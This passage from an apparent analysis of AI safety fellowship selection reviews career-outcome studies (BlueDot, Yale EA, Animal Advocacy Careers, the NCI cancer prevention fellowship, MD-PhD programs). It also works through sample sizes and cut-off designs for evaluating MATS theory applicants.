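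### BlueDot's before-and-after count

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, made one of the more careful attempts to trace careers. It received 450 applications for its 2022 alignment course and made 342 offers. The organisers judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they looked everyone up online, sent out a survey, and counted 123 working on AI safety more or less full-time.

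The difference is 105 people. Of these, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot claimed only to have sped them up or made them more effective. The other 20 had planned a different career or none. BlueDot thought most of them would not be in AI safety without the course.

This is better than asking alumni to remember their old plans, because the organisers had the plans in writing. But the only comparison is between the same people at two dates, and AI safety hired a lot of people between 2022 and 2024. Someone with no plans in January 2022 could have become interested later that year when ChatGPT came out. On the other hand, some of the 85 might have given up without the course, so 20 is neither a maximum nor a minimum. (The organisers also didn't know who had attended each session in 2022, so a few of the 123 may have hardly taken part.)

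BlueDot had applications from the 108 people it didn't admit, and could have looked those people up in the same way. The course would look very different if 10% of them had moved into AI safety than if 30% had.

The figures don't show whether stated interest is a good reason to admit someone, either, because BlueDot didn't report how many of the 324 newcomers had no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. If 100 had no interest, 20% of them moved into the field, compared with 38% of those who were interested. If only 40 had no interest, 50% of them moved into the field, compared with 30% of those who were interested.

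### Yale's interview scores

The effective altruism group at Yale University ran a small introductory fellowship and chose participants by interview. Interviewers scored each applicant from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and roughly the 15 with the highest totals got in. The organisers then noticed that a couple of people who had barely been accepted had become very involved in the group. In *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside checked whether this was a pattern.

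They ranked the fellows in each of four rounds by later engagement, from becoming the group's president down to dropping out and never being seen again. Then they compared this order with the order of the interview scores:

| Round | People interviewed | Correlation among fellows | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
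| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

Each round had at most 17 fellows, so the intervals are very wide. One commenter said that the scores could still be strongly related to engagement, which is possible in any single round but less plausible across all four. With 15 fellows in each round, the pooled correlation is about −0.05, with an interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.25. Allowing for the fellows' narrower range of scores might raise the upper end to 0.4. The interviews could therefore have been about as informative as the scores from MATS's application reviewers, or not informative at all.

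Another commenter suggested measuring the engagement of everyone who had been interviewed. The organisers replied that they knew of perhaps three rejected applicants who had later become involved at all, and all three had reapplied and completed the fellowship. It is hard to tell whether this shows that the interviewers chose well, because rejection discourages people, and several activities on the engagement scale, such as leading a fellowship discussion group, were hardly open to people who had never been fellows. A theory program could compare accepted and rejected applicants more easily, since people who were rejected can still write papers on decision theory.

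In autumn 2020 the organisers kept the interviews but admitted everyone they had interviewed, so a later analysis would include the low scorers. MATS has too few mentors to do this. The organisers of an online course in agent foundations might be able to, and they could then test several predictors on people a mentor would have turned away.

### Two randomised trials of career advice

Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work that benefits animals, has used the most rigorous study design in effective altruism. It randomly refused half the applicants to two of its services, an advising call of about an hour (134 applicants) and a nine-week online course (321 applicants). Because refusal was random, the accepted applicants had no expected advantage over the refused ones at the start, so any later difference beyond chance is the effect of the service.

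This comparison is weakened because not everyone answered the follow-up survey six months later. People who had been refused were less likely to reply, and those who did may have been unusually keen. The charity reported modest benefits from both services. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant. The charity also compared people's jobs on LinkedIn, which doesn't depend on replies, and found the results promising, but it did this only 7 to 13 months after they had applied, which is too soon for most career changes. A commenter who had helped with the study recommended repeating the LinkedIn check later, with an outside rater who didn't know which group each person was in.

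Organizations dislike refusing applicants at random. In its review of 2020, Animal Advocacy Careers wrote that it had assigned half the applicants for one service to a control group and would "not repeat this". It found the number of people it served slightly disappointing, and the trial was partly why the number was low.

A trial can also show who gains most from a program. The charity's impression, with some support from its data, was that calls helped most when the person was already trying to help animals but didn't know much about effective altruism. Testing an impression like that takes a much larger trial, because detecting a difference in effect between two equal halves of the applicants requires about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

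### The cancer prevention fellowship

The US National Cancer Institute runs a fellowship that is similar in purpose to MATS but much longer. Each year the institute takes 10 to 15 researchers from many disciplines and trains them in cancer prevention for up to four years, hoping they will stay in the field. Faupel-Badger, Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention*, compared 119 of its alumni with 85 people who had been interviewed and turned down. They chose interviewees rather than all applicants because the institute had already judged interviewees to be competitive. All 85 had done postdoctoral training elsewhere.

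Of the alumni, 52.1% spent most of their working time on cancer prevention, compared with 15.3% of the unsuccessful applicants. The two groups differed in age, discipline, type of doctorate and employer, so Faupel-Badger and colleagues adjusted for these and other characteristics. The adjusted odds ratio was 4.99, with a 95% interval from 1.91 to 13.0. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by five would raise a 15% chance to about 47%, and the ends of the interval would raise it to about 26% and 70%.

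A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the alumni probably still had some head start, because the committee had met all the applicants and presumably preferred those who seemed most committed to prevention. Adjusting for age or degree cannot remove that advantage. Among the 38 applicants who had left the field or never entered it, 58% said that their interests had changed, compared with 2 of the 14 alumni. The fellowship may have kept people interested, or the committee may have noticed at the interview whose interest would last.

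Some of the adjustments are questionable too, because the fellowship may itself have changed people's employers and disciplines. It took place at the National Institutes of Health, where 39.5% of the alumni worked at the time of the study, compared with 10.6% of the applicants. If training there led to a job there, adjusting for employer removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure. An analyst studying theorists would make the same mistake by adjusting for whether people worked at a theory organisation.

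Alumni might also use the term "cancer prevention" more broadly, because they spent years in a program with that name. MATS alumni may do the same with "alignment".

The fellowship repeated the comparison ten years later. *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* (Sherrer, Faupel-Badger and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 189 alumni and 52 people who had been interviewed but hadn't joined. Most of the 52 had probably been turned down, but some had declined a place. Among alumni, 49.2% worked mostly in cancer prevention, compared with 30.6% of those who hadn't joined, a gap of 19 points, down from 37 in the earlier comparison.

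The applicants' rate had doubled, most likely because of who replied, so the change doesn't show that the fellowship had become half as effective. Sherrer and colleagues put the alumni response rate at over 70%, but they left out people they couldn't reach. Of everyone eligible, 53% of alumni (189 of 355) and 9% of applicants (52 of 569) replied. Sherrer and colleagues acknowledge that a rejected applicant whose career had gone badly would have little reason to answer. The people who declined a place may have raised the applicants' rate further, since the committee had wanted them.

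One result of the 2026 study bears directly on selection. It compared four groups, taking applicants without a background in epidemiology as the baseline:

| | Alumni | Applicants who didn't join |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology | 9.4 times the odds | 11 times the odds |
| No epidemiology | 6 times the odds | Baseline |

Epidemiologists who didn't join the fellowship were as likely to work in the field as those who did, but among everyone else, alumni had six times the odds of people who didn't join. If these results are taken at face value, epidemiologists were the safest choice for a program that wanted a high placement rate, but the fellowship made a difference only to the others. A theory program could face the same choice between mathematicians who already work on agent foundations and biologists who have never heard of it.

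The figures are too weak to establish this, though. Only 16 applicants were in epidemiology, and the interval around their figure runs from 1.7 to 69. The survey also recorded people's disciplines in 2024, long after they had applied. The fellowship had paid for many alumni to take a degree in public health, so some of those counted as epidemiologists probably entered the field because of the fellowship.

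### 4,659 doctors trained for research

*Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) had a large enough sample. MD-PhD programs train physicians to do research and take more than eight years on average. Their admissions committees want to know which applicants will still be doing research decades later. Predicting this is about as hard as picking theorists.

Brass and colleagues used records of 4,659 graduates of 80 programs, with their college grades, medical admission test scores and the number of years between college and the program. They fitted a model to 70% of the graduates and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this 20 times. The publication models for MATS fellows had no such test on new people. The measures didn't predict who ended up in a research-oriented workplace. Among those who did, they didn't predict who spent at least half their time on research,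 even between the top and bottom fifths on grades or test scores.

A smaller dataset covered 593 people who had entered the programs at the University of Pennsylvania and the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. It included the committees' overall scores, which took account of essays, references and interviews. Adding these scores didn't help to predict which 70 people left without both degrees, how much the others published or where they later worked. In an earlier survey, 57% of program directors thought the years people spent in research jobs before applying definitely or probably predicted a long-term commitment to research, but Brass and colleagues found no sign that they did.

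This matters for theory mentors, because experienced committees with plenty of information couldn't tell which of the students they admitted would stay in research. But it doesn't show that admitting people at random would have worked as well, since everyone in the study had been admitted, and everyone in the larger dataset had also graduated. As with the coding test at MATS, people who got in despite a poor result on one measure probably had other strengths. The same limit applies to a Vanderbilt University study, *Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes*, which looked only at enrolled students and warned against applying its results to scores outside their range.

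Brass and colleagues also used a fairly demanding standard for prediction, treating an AUC of 0.70 as the lowest acceptable value. A measure with an AUC of 0.65 would count as "did not predict", though many committees would be glad to have one.

This study covers 4,659 graduates but no rejected applicants, so it is less useful for deciding whom to admit than a much smaller study that followed both groups. About 1,800 people apply to MD-PhD programs each year and 700 enrol, so there are many rejected applicants to follow. Many of them presumably become doctors or scientists by another route.

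### Following theory applicants

MATS could copy the cancer prevention study by comparing theory applicants who got an offer with those whom mentors had ranked but couldn't take. In summer 2026, the first group had 36 people and the second had 39. Mentors had judged both groups acceptable, and MATS holds the same application materials for everyone in them, so the first group's head start over the second should be much smaller than fellows' head start over applicants in general.

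The number of people needed in each group, for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level, is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For 20% and 50% this is (1.32 + 0.54)² / 0.09, or about 38. One round of MATS therefore has almost exactly enough people to detect a very large difference. It has far too few for anything smaller:

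| True rates of becoming a theorist | Needed in each group | Chance of detection with 36 and 39 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | 38 | 79% |
| 20% and 40% | 81 | 47% |
| 20% and 30% | 293 | 17% |

Most useful programs probably have effects nearer the bottom of the table. An admissions committee would be very happy to raise the rate from 20% to 30%, but a study of one round would fail to detect that difference five times out of six. Collecting enough people would take eight rounds, or nearly three years at three rounds a year, plus the time their careers take to develop.

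Even the first row is optimistic. If people answered a survey at the same rates as in the 2015 cancer study, 59% of one group and 43% of the other, the chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 50% would fall to about half. Looking up people's papers instead of surveying them would avoid this. A harder problem is that many of the 36 people MATS counts under Theory may have joined empirical streams. If only ten of them joined theory streams, the chance of detecting even this large a difference would be below half.

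Some of the 39 will also reapply and get in. *MATS fellow selection* found that returning applicants did better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them got through the early stages. The analyst should leave these people in the group without offers, because moving them would remove its most persistent members and make the fellowship look better than it is. But leaving them in makes an effect harder to detect. If the program raises everyone's chance of becoming a theorist from 20% to 50%, and a third of the 39 get in later, then 30% of that group become theorists instead of 20%, and the chance of detecting the difference drops to about two in five. Others will go to PIBBSS or find a mentor themselves, so the comparison would show what MATS adds beyond the next best option, which is probably what a funder wants to know.

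The larger group of applicants without offers is more promising for studying selection. Of the 229 Theory applicants who reached the final stage, 193 got no offer. If half of those 193 had a mathematics degree, MATS would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 18%. With all 651 applicants, it could detect a difference between 5% and 11%. There won't be enough theory fellows for such a precise comparison for many years. Many of the 651 may have had only a passing interest in theory, since it was easy to tick another track, but MATS could use their written answers to identify the serious ones.

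This would also test the claim in *MATS fellow selection* that MATS should not expect much from changing its admissions process, because the applicant pool limits the quality of fellows more than the scoring does. Its only evidence is that mentor ratings stayed much the same from cohort to cohort. If some rejected applicants went on to do better theory than most of the fellows, the pool would not have been the limit.

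### Applicants on either side of a line

A stricter comparison uses only people close to a cut-off. Someone who scores just above a line is much like someone who scores just below it, except that one gets in and the other doesn't. If the share who become theorists jumps at the line, the program is probably the cause. When crossing the line only improves a person's chance of getting in, the effect of attending is

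effect = jump in the outcome / jump in the chance of getting in.

MATS already has one such line, the cutoff on the composite score that decided which Empirical applicants went on to apply to mentors. It would be almost useless for this purpose because mentors ranked hardly anyone who scored just above it. If crossing the line raised the chance of a place by two percentage points, and attending raised the chance of some later success by 50 points, the rate of success would jump by only one point, too little to detect. MATS also advanced some applicants from below the line because they had been picked out as promising, and an analyst would have to treat them separately. According to *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, mentors ranked about 11% of one such group, whom MATS had advanced on a language model's recommendation, compared with about 19% of those who had advanced normally.

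For theorists, the better comparison is between the last person in each mentor's ranking to get an offer and the first to miss out. Both applied to the same mentor, often to work on the same subject. But this uses only two people per stream, so with 12 theory streams in every round, collecting 38 pairs would take a little over a year. Mentors would also have to fix the number of places before reading the applications. If they instead stop making offers where they see a drop in quality, the two people won't be alike.

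Suppose that, over several years, 35% of the last people admitted became theorists and 25% of the first people to miss out. The effect at the line would be about ten points. If 50% of all those with offers and 20% of all those without became theorists, and the effect was the same for everyone, then 40% of the first group would have succeeded without the program. The mentors' choices would account for 20 of the 30 points, and MATS would have good evidence that they can recognise a future theorist. (These figures are invented, and the effect may well not be the same for everyone.)

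It would be better still to draw lots, for example by letting MATS toss a coin when a mentor can't choose between two applicants for the last place. Animal Advocacy Careers turned people away for the sake of its experiment, but a theory mentor with more acceptable applicants than places has to reject someone anyway. Applications predicted ratings weakly even for experimentalists, so mentors should probably be indifferent between applicants more often than they are, though they may object that they are never truly indifferent.

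All of these designs depend on finding people years after a program has turned them down. When the cancer institute tried in 2024, it had no working contact details for 96 of its 569 eligible applicants (a few of whom had died), and another 153 emails bounced. MATS could ask every theory applicant now for permission to follow their work, an email address they expect to keep, and a link to where they publish. Later, it could ask theorists who don't know which applicants became fellows to assess their papers.
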